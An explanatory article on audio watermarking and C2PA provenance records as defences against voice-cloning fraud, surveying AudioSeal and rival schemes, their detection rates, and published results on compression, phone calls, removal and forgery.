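# Watermarks and provenance records for synthetic speech as a defence against voice cloning

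## What marking speech at creation means

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that imitates their voice. It has ordinary uses, such as narration and dubbing, but it also lets fraudsters impersonate people. One proposed defence is for the company that generates the speech to mark it at creation, so that software can later recognise the clip as synthetic. The mark may be a watermark, which is an inaudible signal in the sound itself, or a signed record of origin attached to the file. The main open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body that the Linux Foundation hosts.

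In an invented case, a fraudster finds a video of a young man, Owen, talking for about a minute. He uploads the audio to a commercial speech generator, types a script, and gets back a clip in which Owen's voice says he has crashed a hired car and needs £2,000 by the evening. The fraudster sends the clip to Owen's grandmother, Ruth, as a voice message from an unknown number. She does not reply, so he rings her and plays the same clip into the call.

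The fraud depends on Ruth knowing Owen's voice well. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, start from the premise that speech models can now produce voices "indistinguishable from real ones". Fletcher, writing for a company that sells synthetic speech, concedes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that such speech used to sound robotic and has become much harder to spot. Neither source tests this claim with listeners, and some clones no doubt still sound wrong. But catching those doesn't tell a listener whether she has missed better ones, and Ruth is hearing this clone through a phone speaker while worried about her grandson.

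### Watermark, signed record and speech classifier

If the generator puts a watermark in everything it produces, the watermark is part of the sound of Ruth's voice message. A watermark detector, which is software that looks for that particular watermark, can then report whether it is present. Some watermarks also carry a payload of a few bits that identify the model or the account used to make the clip.

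A positive result is good evidence that the company's tool produced at least part of the speech. It is not evidence of fraud, because an audiobook made with the same tool would give the same result. OpenAI, which runs a public page for checking files for its own marks, warns that a match does not confirm that content is accurate or unedited, or identify who made it or why. Ruth cannot trace the account that generated the speech, though the company may be able to.

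A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, and it cannot show that a human spoke the words. According to OpenAI, the content may predate the marks or come from a product that does not add them. Compression, noise or editing may have degraded the watermark, or the clip may be too short. The detector also checks for only one company's watermark, so it will miss speech made with another company's generator or with a model on the fraudster's own computer.

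Content Credentials, the signed records that the C2PA standard defines, hold more information than a watermark but are easier to lose. If the record is intact, a checker can show Ruth who signed it, when, and that the signer described the clip as AI-generated. She has to read the description because a record alone does not mean that a clip is synthetic. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard to certify genuine material.

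According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checker may find no record because the tool that made the file does not conform to the standard or because something stripped the record afterwards. C2PA advises caution with any content whose record is missing or invalid. This advice is hard to follow with voice messages, since the real ones Owen sends from his phone very probably arrive without a record too.

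A speech classifier is a model that uses traces of synthesis to estimate whether speech is artificial. It does not need a mark, so it can be run on a clip from any generator. A positive result means that the clip resembles the synthetic speech in the classifier's training data, so synthetic speech from a new generator may test negative.

San Roman and colleagues compared their own watermark with a classifier trained to tell real speech from the output of Voicebox, a speech model from Meta. They tested both methods on 2,000 clips of about five seconds each, and both scored perfectly. But the classifier did markedly worse when the real recordings had first gone through software that breaks speech down and rebuilds it. It had probably learned to recognise the rebuilding, which real and synthetic clips now had in common. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the weakness is plausible,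 and they expect it to grow as synthetic speech gets closer to real speech.

### How Content Credentials work in an audio file

The generator writes the record when it exports the clip. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. It is the text of version 2.3 of the standard, which is now at version 2.4.

The software begins with a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. For a newly made file, one assertion must record that the file was created and what kind of source it came from. The value for the output of a generative model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other assertions can name the tool and the time of creation, or list later actions such as trimming or changing the speed or encoding. C2PA separates the signer's own statements from those the software merely gathered, such as details a user typed in, and does not attribute the gathered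 ones to the signer. If the fraudster managed to enter a description such as "message from Owen", the company would not be vouching for it.

The software then links the record to the file by computing a cryptographic hash, a short value that a fixed procedure derives from the file's bytes and that changes completely if even one byte changes. The calculation leaves out the part of the file that holds the record, since the record cannot contain a hash of itself. C2PA calls this link the hard binding. It stops anyone from moving a valid record from one clip to another.

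The software then lists the statements, each with its own hash, in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the signer's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the record includes in an X.509 certificate, the type secure websites use. The certificate identifies the signer, and a certificate authority vouches for that identity. The signer can also add a time-stamp from a separate authority so that people can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

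A checker confirms that the record has the required form, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones, tests the signature, and checks that the certificate was in date and has not been revoked by its issuer. C2PA calls a record that passes "Valid". The record is "Trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list, either C2PA's own or one that the checker's user has added. This difference matters in fraud cases because a signer whom no listed authority has vouched for can still produce a Valid record. C2PA also tests whether products conform to the standard. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, with more in the queue.

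Where the record sits depends on the audio format. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, in version 2.2, places it as follows:

- in an MP3 or FLAC file, inside the ID3 tag, the block that usually holds the title and artist;
- in a WAV file, in a chunk labelled "C2PA" at the end;
- in an M4A file, in a box ahead of the sound data.

Version 2.3 adds Ogg Vorbis to the formats that can hold a record. All of these formats store the record alongside the audio rather than in the sound itself.

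A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the speech is honest. C2PA states as a principle that its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. The clip that reached Ruth could carry a Trusted record that correctly names the generator and the time, and its story of a crashed car would still be false. A signed and unaltered recording of the real Owen could also contain a lie. Even for this narrower job, the standard may not be ready. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

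### Losing the record and finding it again

The fraudster downloads his clip from the generator as an MP3 with its provenance record attached. If he forwards that exact file and Ruth uploads it to a checker, she will see that it is AI-generated. He has good reason to remove the record first, and doing so takes no skill. C2PA warns users that re-exporting a file through a tool that drops metadata can strip the credentials, and he can do this deliberately. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) notes that people can remove this kind of record but cannot easily fake or alter it.

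The record may disappear even if he does nothing. C2PA acknowledges that platforms outside the standard may routinely remove or corrupt metadata during distribution. If the messaging app compresses the clip again on upload, the bytes change and the old hash no longer matches, so the check would fail even if the app had copied the record exactly. The app would have to write and sign a new record that declares the conversion.

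When the fraudster plays the clip over the phone, only the sound reaches Ruth. The file and its provenance record stay on his computer. If Ruth records the call, she gets a new file with no link to the original, and only something in the sound itself could connect the two.

Soft binding is C2PA's answer to this separation. It uses a watermark or a fingerprint to find a file's Content Credentials after the two have parted. A fingerprint is a value computed from the sound as it is, much as a music-matching service identifies a song from a short sample, and it adds nothing to the clip. C2PA describes the recovery in these steps:

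1. At creation, the generator places a watermark in the clip whose payload is a unique identifier, and stores a copy of the record in an online repository.
2. A checker later receives the clip without a record, detects the watermark and reads the identifier.
3. It sends the identifier to the repository, which returns the stored record.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the clip and compares it with one saved in the record. If the two differ, somebody has altered the clip or has moved the watermark onto other speech.

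If a clip has no watermark, the checker can search by fingerprint alone. Such matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them.

Ruth could still trace a voice message stripped of its record back to the generator's signed statement, but the recovered record would be weaker evidence than one that arrives intact. Its hash belongs to the original file, so it cannot confirm that her copy is unchanged, and C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. Recovery also requires that the generator stored the record, which C2PA leaves to the creator. The watermark must have survived transmission and must use a method on C2PA's list. ElevenLabs marks speech with SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, and Fletcher describes its addition to the list only as a possibility.

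### Detection rate and false positive rate

A signature check gives a definite answer. A file does not acquire a valid signature by accident, so OpenAI describes signed metadata as free of false positives. Watermark detectors and speech classifiers instead produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a clip is flagged. For a watermark detector, the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of marked clips that it correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips that it wrongly flags. For a classifier, the same rates are measured on synthetic and genuine clips, respectively. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

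San Roman and colleagues, who introduced Meta's AudioSeal watermark, show with an example why the false positive rate deserves closer attention. If a platform handles one billion clips a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a detection rate of 0.5 wrongly flags about a million clips daily, all of which need review, and still misses half of the marked ones.

How much a flag is worth depends on how common marked clips are. If *p* is the share of clips that carry the mark, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

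*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If one clip in 10,000 on that platform carries the mark (an invented figure), the detector correctly flags 50,000 clips and wrongly flags about a million, so about one flag in 21 is right. With a false positive rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag only about 1,000 clips, and 98% of flags would be right.

Ruth's position is different because she has a single clip and good reason to suspect it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the message carries the mark, a flag from the same mediocre detector will be right 99.8% of the time. A negative result would only lower that chance to about a third.

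### The four premises

For marking to protect Ruth, four things have to be true.

1. *Generators mark their output.* The fraudster happened to use a company that does. He could have looked for one that does not.
2. *The mark reaches the listener.* It has to come through the messaging app's compression in one case and the telephone line in the other, along with anything the fraudster does to remove it.
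3. *The mark appears only on that generator's output.* Forgery means putting a generator's watermark on speech that the generator did not make. If forgery is easy, somebody could mark a real recording of Owen and have it dismissed as a clone.
4. *Somebody checks.* Ruth, or her phone company or messaging app on her behalf, has to run the right detector before she sends the money.

If a generator adds no mark, or the mark is lost, or nobody looks for it, Ruth gets no warning, but she is no worse off than before as long as she doesn't take the lack of a warning as reassurance. If the third premise fails and marks turn up on genuine speech, people can dispute every positive result, including the correct ones. Average figures also overstate how well the first two premises hold in cases of fraud, because the fraudster chooses both the generator and the route by which the clip reaches her.

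## How an inaudible speech watermark works

A company can add a watermark to speech after generating it, called post-hoc watermarking, or build a speech model that produces the watermark as it generates the speech. San Roman and colleagues, most of them at Meta and the French research institute Inria, published the post-hoc watermark AudioSeal in 2024. Researchers have since reused parts of it in their own designs or compared their designs against it.

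### AudioSeal's two networks

Digital sound is a list of numbers, called samples, that record the height of the sound wave at regular intervals. AudioSeal works at 16,000 samples a second. Its first neural network, the watermark generator, takes the speech *s* and computes a second, much quieter waveform δ of the same length. The marked clip is the sum *s* + δ. The network computes δ from the speech, so δ differs from clip to clip.

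The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the watermark is present in each sample, so a ten-second voice message produces 160,000 probabilities. Both networks take their structure from EnCodec, a neural codec (a compression system in which a neural network rebuilds sound from a compact code). The watermark generator condenses each second of speech into 50 steps, then expands them into a waveform at the full sample rate.

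### Training the networks together

The researchers trained the two networks jointly on 4,500 hours of recorded speech, cut into one-second excerpts. In each round, the watermark generator marks some excerpts, the training software damages them, and the detector estimates which samples still carry the mark. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce a weighted sum of several errors, called losses.

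Part of the damage teaches the detector where a watermark starts and stops. The software picks five points in the marked second and treats the next tenth of a second at each. It restores the original unmarked speech with probability 0.4, inserts silence with probability 0.2, inserts sound from another recording with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves the passage alone. The localisation loss then scores the detector's answers:

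*L*<sub>loc</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> BCE(*D*(*s′*)<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *s′* is the excerpt that the detector receives, either unmarked or marked and then altered, and *T* is its number of samples. *D*(*s′*)<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability the detector assigns to sample *t* being marked, and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if that sample is marked and 0 if it is not. BCE is binary cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. For a marked sample, the loss is about 0.1 if the detector's probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

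The detector also trains on plenty of unmarked speech. Designers of earlier watermarks often had copyright protection in mind and assumed that every clip being checked was marked. San Roman and colleagues argue that detectors built on this assumption perform poorly, or look better than they are, when most clips carry no mark.

To teach the detector to find the watermark after editing, the software also applies an ordinary edit to the marked speech, such as a filter, an echo, added noise, or a change of volume or speed. It most often chooses the edits that the detector currently handles worst. Training depends on tracing each error back through every calculation, which MP3 compression doesn't allow. The software therefore compresses the clip before passing it to the detector, but skips the compression step when tracing errors back.

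These two lessons alone would favour a loud watermark. The loudness loss pushes the other way by using auditory masking, the ear's failure to notice a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range. The software splits the speech and the watermark into frequency bands, cuts each band into short overlapping windows, and computes for band *b* and window *w*

*l*<sub>*b*</sub><sup>*w*</sup> = Loudness(δ<sub>*b*</sub><sup>*w*</sup>) − Loudness(*s*<sub>*b*</sub><sup>*w*</sup>).

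The loss is a weighted sum of these differences, with the largest weights on the largest differences. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the watermark stands out most, and much less on places where nobody could hear it. Further losses limit the overall size of δ and compare the sound before and after marking.

The resulting signal is fairly strong but well placed. By its designers' figures, AudioSeal's watermark has roughly 1/400 of the energy of the speech, against about 1/6,700 for WavMark, a 2023 watermark they used for comparison. Listeners still rated AudioSeal higher on average. Pierre Fernandez, one of its designers, describes the test in his thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). At least 20 people rated each of 100 ten-second clips on a scale from 0 to 100. The originals averaged 80.5, AudioSeal's versions 77.1 and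 WavMark's 71.5. A heavily compressed version, included to check the raters, averaged 53.2. The reported spread on each watermark's score is six or seven points either way, so their order is less certain than the finding that both came fairly close to the original.

### The payload

AudioSeal can carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different messages. The watermark generator stores 32 learned sets of numbers, two for each bit, with one representing 0 and the other 1. It adds up the 16 sets that match the message and mixes the total into its calculation at every time step, so the message shapes the whole watermark. The detector has 16 further outputs for each audio sample, one for each bit.

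To read a message, the software averages these outputs over the samples that appear to be marked. It then compares the result with the messages that the company has assigned to its models or accounts and picks the one that differs in the fewest bits, which corrects some misreadings. Two random 16-bit messages differ in eight places on average, so a company that has assigned only a few can usually find the right one despite several errors. If it has assigned all 65,536 possible messages, a single misread bit gives a message that belongs to another model or account. A company with more customers than that cannot give each one its own message.

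San Roman and colleagues tested this with 100 random messages, each placed in 1,000 five-second clips, and simulated longer lists by adding messages that no clip carried. They set the detector to a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and averaged the results over a range of edits. In the table, correct attribution is the share of all marked clips that the detector flagged and the software traced to the right message. False attribution is the share of flagged clips that the software traced to a wrong message.

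| Candidate messages | AudioSeal, correct | AudioSeal, false | WavMark, correct | WavMark, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 2.5% | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 61.4% | 6.8% | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 59.3% | 9.0% | 56.6% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 4.0% |

AudioSeal correctly attributed 59.3% of edited clips to one model among 1,000, although the paper's introduction says it "almost perfectly attributes" them. Most of the shortfall comes from failures of detection. Even with a single candidate, where no wrong match is possible, the software identified only 68.2% of the clips. With 10,000 candidates, roughly one flagged clip in eight is attributed to the wrong source, so a company that closed accounts on this evidence alone would close some belonging to innocent customers.

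### How well detection worked in the designers' tests

The main robustness test, from 2024, used 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. The researchers tested the clips unedited and after each of 14 edits. For each of these 15 conditions, they calculated the AUC, the probability that a random marked clip scores higher than a random unmarked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AudioSeal averaged 0.97 and WavMark averaged 0.84.

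Most of the edits were harsher than those in AudioSeal's training. For example, the MP3 files had a quarter of the bit rate used in training, and the speed-up was 25%, compared with a maximum of 10% in training. WavMark's accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers sped clips up, removed their high frequencies or passed them through EnCodec. AudioSeal's accuracy was 98% or higher in all three cases.

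Its accuracy was only 61% after a high-pass filter removed everything below 1,500 Hz, compared with 100% for WavMark. The loudness loss explains this, because it puts the watermark where speech has the most energy, mostly at low frequencies. Fernandez considers it better to be weak at low frequencies, since losing them also does more harm to the speech. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, speech scored 1.85 after this filter and 2.93 after one that removed everything above 1,500 Hz. This argument is reasonable for accidental damage, but a fraudster needs only intelligible words and a recognisable voice, and Ruth might blame a thin sound on a bad line.

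The accuracy figures also overstate how well both systems would perform in practice. For each edit, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result, but someone checking an unknown clip doesn't know which edits it has been through. The 68.2% from the attribution test is probably more realistic, because that test used shorter clips and a false positive rate fixed in advance.

When only one second in ten carried the watermark, the stretch AudioSeal flagged overlapped almost exactly with the marked stretch, scoring 0.99 out of 1, against 0.35 for WavMark. This would help if a fraudster spliced a generated sentence into a genuine recording of Owen, but the checker would have to look at the results sample by sample. By default, AudioSeal flags a whole clip when its average watermark probability exceeds 0.5, and a clip with one marked second in ten would average only about 0.1.

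AudioSeal's detector is also fast because it goes through a clip once, whereas WavMark's has to try many starting positions. On unmarked clips of one to ten seconds, it took about 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for WavMark's. Platforms would spend most of their checking time on unmarked clips, so this difference could determine whether they can check every clip.

In the comparison with the Voicebox classifier, re-synthesising the genuine speech cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to between 70% and 91%, and the classifier wrongly flagged between 11% and 19% of the genuine clips as synthetic. It did worst when Voicebox had filled in only 30% of a recording. AudioSeal's accuracy stayed at 100%, but its task was much easier because the researchers had watermarked all the synthetic clips and none of the genuine ones, and they did not edit the clips afterwards.

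A more basic limit, according to Fernandez, is that no mathematical theory gives the chance that unmarked speech will score as high as a given clip. The designers can estimate the false positive rate only by testing unmarked recordings, and even if they find no false positives in 10,000 recordings, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000. A large platform needs a much lower rate. He concludes that AudioSeal should serve as a filter for suspicious content and not as proof that a clip is fake or authentic.

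### PerTh and SynthID

Two commercial watermarks also work on finished audio, although their makers disclose much less about them. Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices, introduced PerTh (from "perceptual" and "threshold") in *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023). Like AudioSeal, PerTh relies on auditory masking and places its data in the frequencies most common in speech. During training, Resemble AI added noise to marked clips, stretched them and shifted them in time before the decoder read the data. The company says that the decoder can recover the payload from any part of a clip that isn't silent, and that recovery stays near 100% after edits such as resampling and re-encoding.

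Neither this description nor the later *An invisible watermark for every voice we generate* gives the payload size or a false positive rate, so nobody can compare the claim with AudioSeal's results. The later page does include the caveat that "no watermark is unconditionally unremovable". The earlier description's claim that a watermark can prove nobody has tampered with a clip is doubtful, because a mark designed to survive editing is poorly suited to detecting edits, and a cryptographic hash detects them better.

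Google DeepMind built the audio version of SynthID for Lyria, its music model, and announced it in *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, the software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to this picture and converts the result back into sound. A detector can scan different points of a track to find out whether only part of it came from the model. The company says the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates.

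Fletcher says that when ElevenLabs uses SynthID on speech, each file gets its own pattern, and the marking does not delay the start of playback, which matters when a customer streams speech as the model generates it. He also says that nobody can copy the mark onto audio from elsewhere. He doesn't explain how this protection works, though a pattern fitted to one file might well fail to match another.

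A company can add post-hoc marking to any speech model without retraining it, but the same method can mark a human voice just as easily. Fernandez lists authenticating real speech among AudioSeal's uses. Anyone with the watermark generator can therefore put the company's mark on a genuine recording of Owen.

### Watermarks made during generation

Post-hoc marking fails when a developer releases a model for people to run on their own computers, because they can delete the line of code that adds the mark. With an in-generation watermark, the speech model itself produces the mark. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes one built into MusicGen, Meta's music generator. MusicGen generates a sequence of tokens, the compact codes used by EnCodec, and a decoder turns them into sound. Many speech models work in a similar way.

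The researchers first trained a version of AudioSeal whose watermark survives the conversion into tokens. They then marked 20,000 hours of music and trained MusicGen on it from scratch. The model learned to reproduce the watermark in its own output. The detector found the mark in 98.6% of 10,000 clips from the smaller of two models, with a false positive rate of about two in 10,000. Replacing the decoder, which takes fairly little compute, lowered the detection rate only to 98.0% with one replacement and 95.1% with another, although the false positive rate with the second was 4.3%.

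*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that MusicGen's output changed significantly only after the researchers had applied AudioSeal to the training clips more than 25 times, so a single, ordinary application would probably not have been enough.

This approach requires the developer to train the model from scratch, and this version carries no payload. It is also less robust. The detector was right 81% of the time after AAC compression, compared with 98% for a post-hoc mark on the same model's music. A user can also weaken the mark by training the model further on unmarked music. The mildest further training cut the detection rate to 76.5%, and more aggressive training cut it to about 2%. San Roman and colleagues argue that by then the output had moved as far from the original music as that of a model trained from scratch on other data, so the user might as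 well have started afresh. But the further training took only a tenth as many steps as the original training, so it could still save a lot of computation.

Other designs avoid full retraining. *GROOT* (2024) works with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into sound. The developer leaves the model unchanged and trains an encoder to blend the payload into the starting noise and a decoder to recover it from the finished audio. *MusicMark* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that such marks are only loosely connected to the content and may not survive when a neural codec rebuilds the sound or software converts it to another voice.

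Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, address this weakness with a system called THRIVE. It feeds the payload into a speech model at more than one stage of generation, so that later stages reinforce the payload embedded earlier. The company can supply a different payload with each customer's request without retraining. One decoder reads the payload from the waveform and another from a spectrogram, and the software picks the more reliable reading for each bit. Average recovery accuracy was 87.6% after other neural networks had rebuilt the speech. THRIVE cannot be added quickly to an existing product because the developer has to train additional layers inside the speech model.

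*DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the timing of the speech by adjusting how long each syllable lasts. It reports strong resistance to attacks that use generative models, which makes sense because a network can rebuild every detail of the waveform and still keep the rhythm. But a short spoken message has few syllables, so it presumably leaves little room for a payload.

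### Marks that a clone inherits

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever makes the speech model. An alternative is to mark Owen's own recordings before anyone clones his voice, in the hope that the clone will reproduce the mark. *LambdaMark* (2026) uses the term "radioactivity" for a watermark's ability to pass from recordings into a model's output. A radioactive watermark could help even when the fraudster uses a generator that doesn't add its own.

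*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the platform that hosts a speaker's recordings marks each upload at the speaker's request and later checks clips that the speaker suspects. The watermark is embedded in the frequencies of the voice and repeats throughout the recording. The decoder averages over the repetitions, so cutting or stretching the speech does limited damage to the watermark. While training the watermarking system, the researchers put the marked speech through steps that many cloning systems share, such as rescaling the sound and rebuilding the waveform from a spectrogram. A cloning model trained on the marked recordings then learns the watermark as if it were part of the voice.

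Newer systems need no such training and can imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech given as a prompt, which is called zero-shot cloning. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing watermarks on three of these systems. In the cloned speech, the decoders for Timbre Watermarking, AudioSeal and WavMark read between 50% and 54% of the payload bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

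VoiceMark does better by marking the parts of a recording that the cloning system has to copy. A neural codec separates the recording into one layer that mainly holds the words and seven that hold the speaker's characteristics, and VoiceMark changes only those seven. After cloning, its decoder read 96% to 98% of the bits correctly, but it picked the wrong message for 7% to 14% of clips when choosing among 100 candidates. These tests don't measure how often the decoder would find a payload in unmarked speech.

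VoiceMark also reduces sound quality more than AudioSeal does, because the codec has to rebuild the whole recording. Its PESQ score was 2.20, against 4.32 for AudioSeal. The gap was smaller when fifteen listeners rated similarity to the original, with VoiceMark scoring 4.25 out of 5 and AudioSeal 4.67. A musician might not accept that loss, but it would hardly matter in a casual video.

A larger obstacle is that the fraudster needs only one unmarked recording. Owen would have to watermark everything he posts, and his older videos would remain exposed. Finding the watermark also means something different here, because Owen's genuine uploads carry the same watermark as the clones made from them. If Ruth's software found it in a voice message, that would show that the sound came from one of his watermarked recordings or from a clone of one. She could treat this as a warning only because Owen's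 phone does not add the watermark to the messages he really sends her.

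## Whether a watermark survives handling and can be trusted

Ruth's software can find a watermark only if the mark is still in the sound when the clip reaches her. AudioSeal did well in its designers' tests, but results were more mixed when other groups later tested it alongside rival watermarks.

### Compression and noise reduction

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, marked 200 five-second clips of professionally recorded speech with each of five watermarks. They then altered the clips and measured the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The watermarks were AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre Watermarking, MaskMark (an earlier design by the same researchers) and Collaborative Watermark, which adds its mark as a speech model turns a spectrogram into sound. The table gives the share of marked clips detected, as a range where the researchers tested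 several versions of an alteration.

| Handling | AudioSeal | Timbre | WavMark | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Loss of everything above 4,000 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits a second | 100% | 68% | 0% | 15% | 26% |
| Four neural speech codecs, under 5 kilobits a second | 0–1% | 1–6% | 0% | 3–7% | 2–44% |
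| Denoising of noisy speech | 2–4% | 0–4% | 0% | 1–3% | 0–1% |

Many messaging apps compress speech with Opus, so these results are encouraging for Ruth's voice message. But in *AudioMarkBench*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested AudioSeal, Timbre Watermarking and WavMark at a range of compression settings and found that Opus could cause very high miss rates while the sound was still acceptable. The choice of threshold may partly explain the difference. Liu and colleagues fixed theirs on unaltered clips, as a real checker would have to, whereas O'Reilly and colleagues reset theirs for each alteration. Liu and colleagues also found that under some alterations error rates differed between male and female voices and between languages, so an average error rate may not apply to Owen.

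Neural speech codecs give poor results because of how watermarks are kept inaudible. A codec saves space by discarding sound that listeners are unlikely to notice, which is where a post-hoc watermark is placed. MP3 and Opus usually leave enough of the watermark to detect. At very low bit rates, a neural codec keeps little beyond the words and the character of the voice, and its decoder fills in plausible fine detail that does not contain the watermark. A denoiser has a similar effect because it removes faint sounds that do not resemble speech.

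O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that low-bitrate codecs and denoisers push every watermark's detection rate close to zero. That slightly overstates their results, since Collaborative Watermark kept a detection rate of around 40% with three of the four speech codecs. They say platforms may adopt neural codecs, whereas noise reduction is already routine in phone and video calls. The denoiser result in the last row of the table is therefore more pressing, although denoising a call from a quiet room might damage a watermark less than denoising the noisy speech used in the test.

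### Training against neural codecs

Designers can make a watermark survive a neural codec by including one in training. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) did this in *CRAW*, with a design based on Timbre Watermarking. In about a tenth of the training rounds, they passed the marked speech through a neural codec before it reached the detector.

The scores here are F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Each detection threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1% on unaltered speech, at which a detector that finds every mark scores about 0.995. On 2,620 clips, CRAW scored 0.987 after EnCodec and 0.826 after a more severe codec, neither of which was used in its training. None of the five older watermarks in the comparison scored above 0.252 after any neural codec. In tests with two denoisers, CRAW scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

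Making the watermark this robust reduced sound quality. In a smaller test on 200 clips, the harsher training alone cut the PESQ quality score from 4.02 to 3.06. Chernin and Fetaya recovered most of the loss by letting the detector rely more on some moments than others, and by removing the mark from the tenth of the spectrogram where it did the most harm. They then repeated each payload bit three times to make up for the lost signal.

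The finished version scored 3.99 on the full test, against 4.25 for AudioSeal. PESQ probably overstates CRAW's quality, because the removal step is designed to cut parts based on their effect on PESQ. A simpler measure is the mark's energy relative to the speech, which was about 1/70 for CRAW and about 1/480 for AudioSeal in the same test. The researchers say a casual listener would not notice the mark, but they did not test this with listeners. Marking a clip took 171 milliseconds instead of 21, which could be a problem for live speech.

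In Chernin and Fetaya's test, AudioSeal scored only 0.150 after EnCodec, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 8% if the false positive rate stayed at 1%. O'Reilly and colleagues had detected every AudioSeal clip after EnCodec, and San Roman and colleagues, who designed AudioSeal, had reported 98% accuracy. Chernin and Fetaya compressed the audio more heavily, running EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, compared with 24 in O'Reilly and colleagues' test and about 12 in the designers'.

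Chernin and Fetaya also scored AudioSeal differently. The two earlier teams used the detector's score for the presence of the mark, but Chernin and Fetaya counted correct payload bits, so a clip with a detectable mark but a scrambled payload would have counted as a miss. Their clips had 22,050 samples a second and AudioSeal works at 16,000, which could have lowered the score further if they did not convert the clips first. The low score is a reason for caution about heavy compression, but it does not mean that AudioSeal usually fails after EnCodec.

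### Phone calls

A traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 Hz, but losing the higher frequencies does not seem to matter much by itself. Removing everything above 4,000 Hz did not affect four of the five watermarks that O'Reilly and colleagues tested. AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre Watermarking all scored above 0.99 when Chernin and Fetaya reduced clips to 8,000 samples a second, a rate typical of phone audio, and then converted them back.

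In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their own watermark on 72 simulated emergency calls recorded at that rate. They moved part of the mark into a band between 345 and 3,618 Hz, which lowered the audio's PESQ score by a quarter of a point. Their software read the mark in all 72 recordings under each of eight conditions, which included MP3 compression and cropping. With so few recordings, the true failure rate could still be about 4%. More importantly, the researchers showed that the mark fits into the phone band but did not send it through a phone network. They marked sound that was already of phone quality and compressed it at no less than 128 kilobits a second, well above what a phone call uses.

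The fraudster might also play the clip through a loudspeaker next to his phone, which adds echo and room noise. The phone may then denoise the sound, and the network may compress it. Echo alone did little harm in O'Reilly and colleagues' test, where detection rates were between 83% and 100%, but background noise defeated some watermarks, and a real call combines all these effects. Yang and colleagues say their watermark is not meant to survive playback and re-recording. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, cite a review of 22 watermarking schemes in which none withstood all 109 test alterations. On this evidence, Ruth's software has a fair chance of finding a good watermark in the voice message but cannot be relied on to find one in the call.

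### Forged watermarks

A watermark that survives handling is useful only if people can trust it. Meta has published AudioSeal's trained networks, so anyone can forge an AudioSeal mark. Yang and colleagues forged 30 marks this way, and all were valid. A company that wants its mark to identify its own speech therefore has to train a private version of the networks.

San Roman and colleagues advise such a company to keep the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training, private too. Someone who has them can calculate how each small change to a recording would alter the detector's score, and use this to push a genuine recording over the detection threshold. The *AudioMarkBench* experiments support this advice. Liu and colleagues could forge marks when they had full access to the watermarking model, but not when they could only submit clips to the detector and read the results, even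 over 10,000 rounds. Secrecy does less to prevent deliberate removal. O'Reilly and colleagues removed watermarks with little loss of quality and no knowledge of the watermarking schemes.

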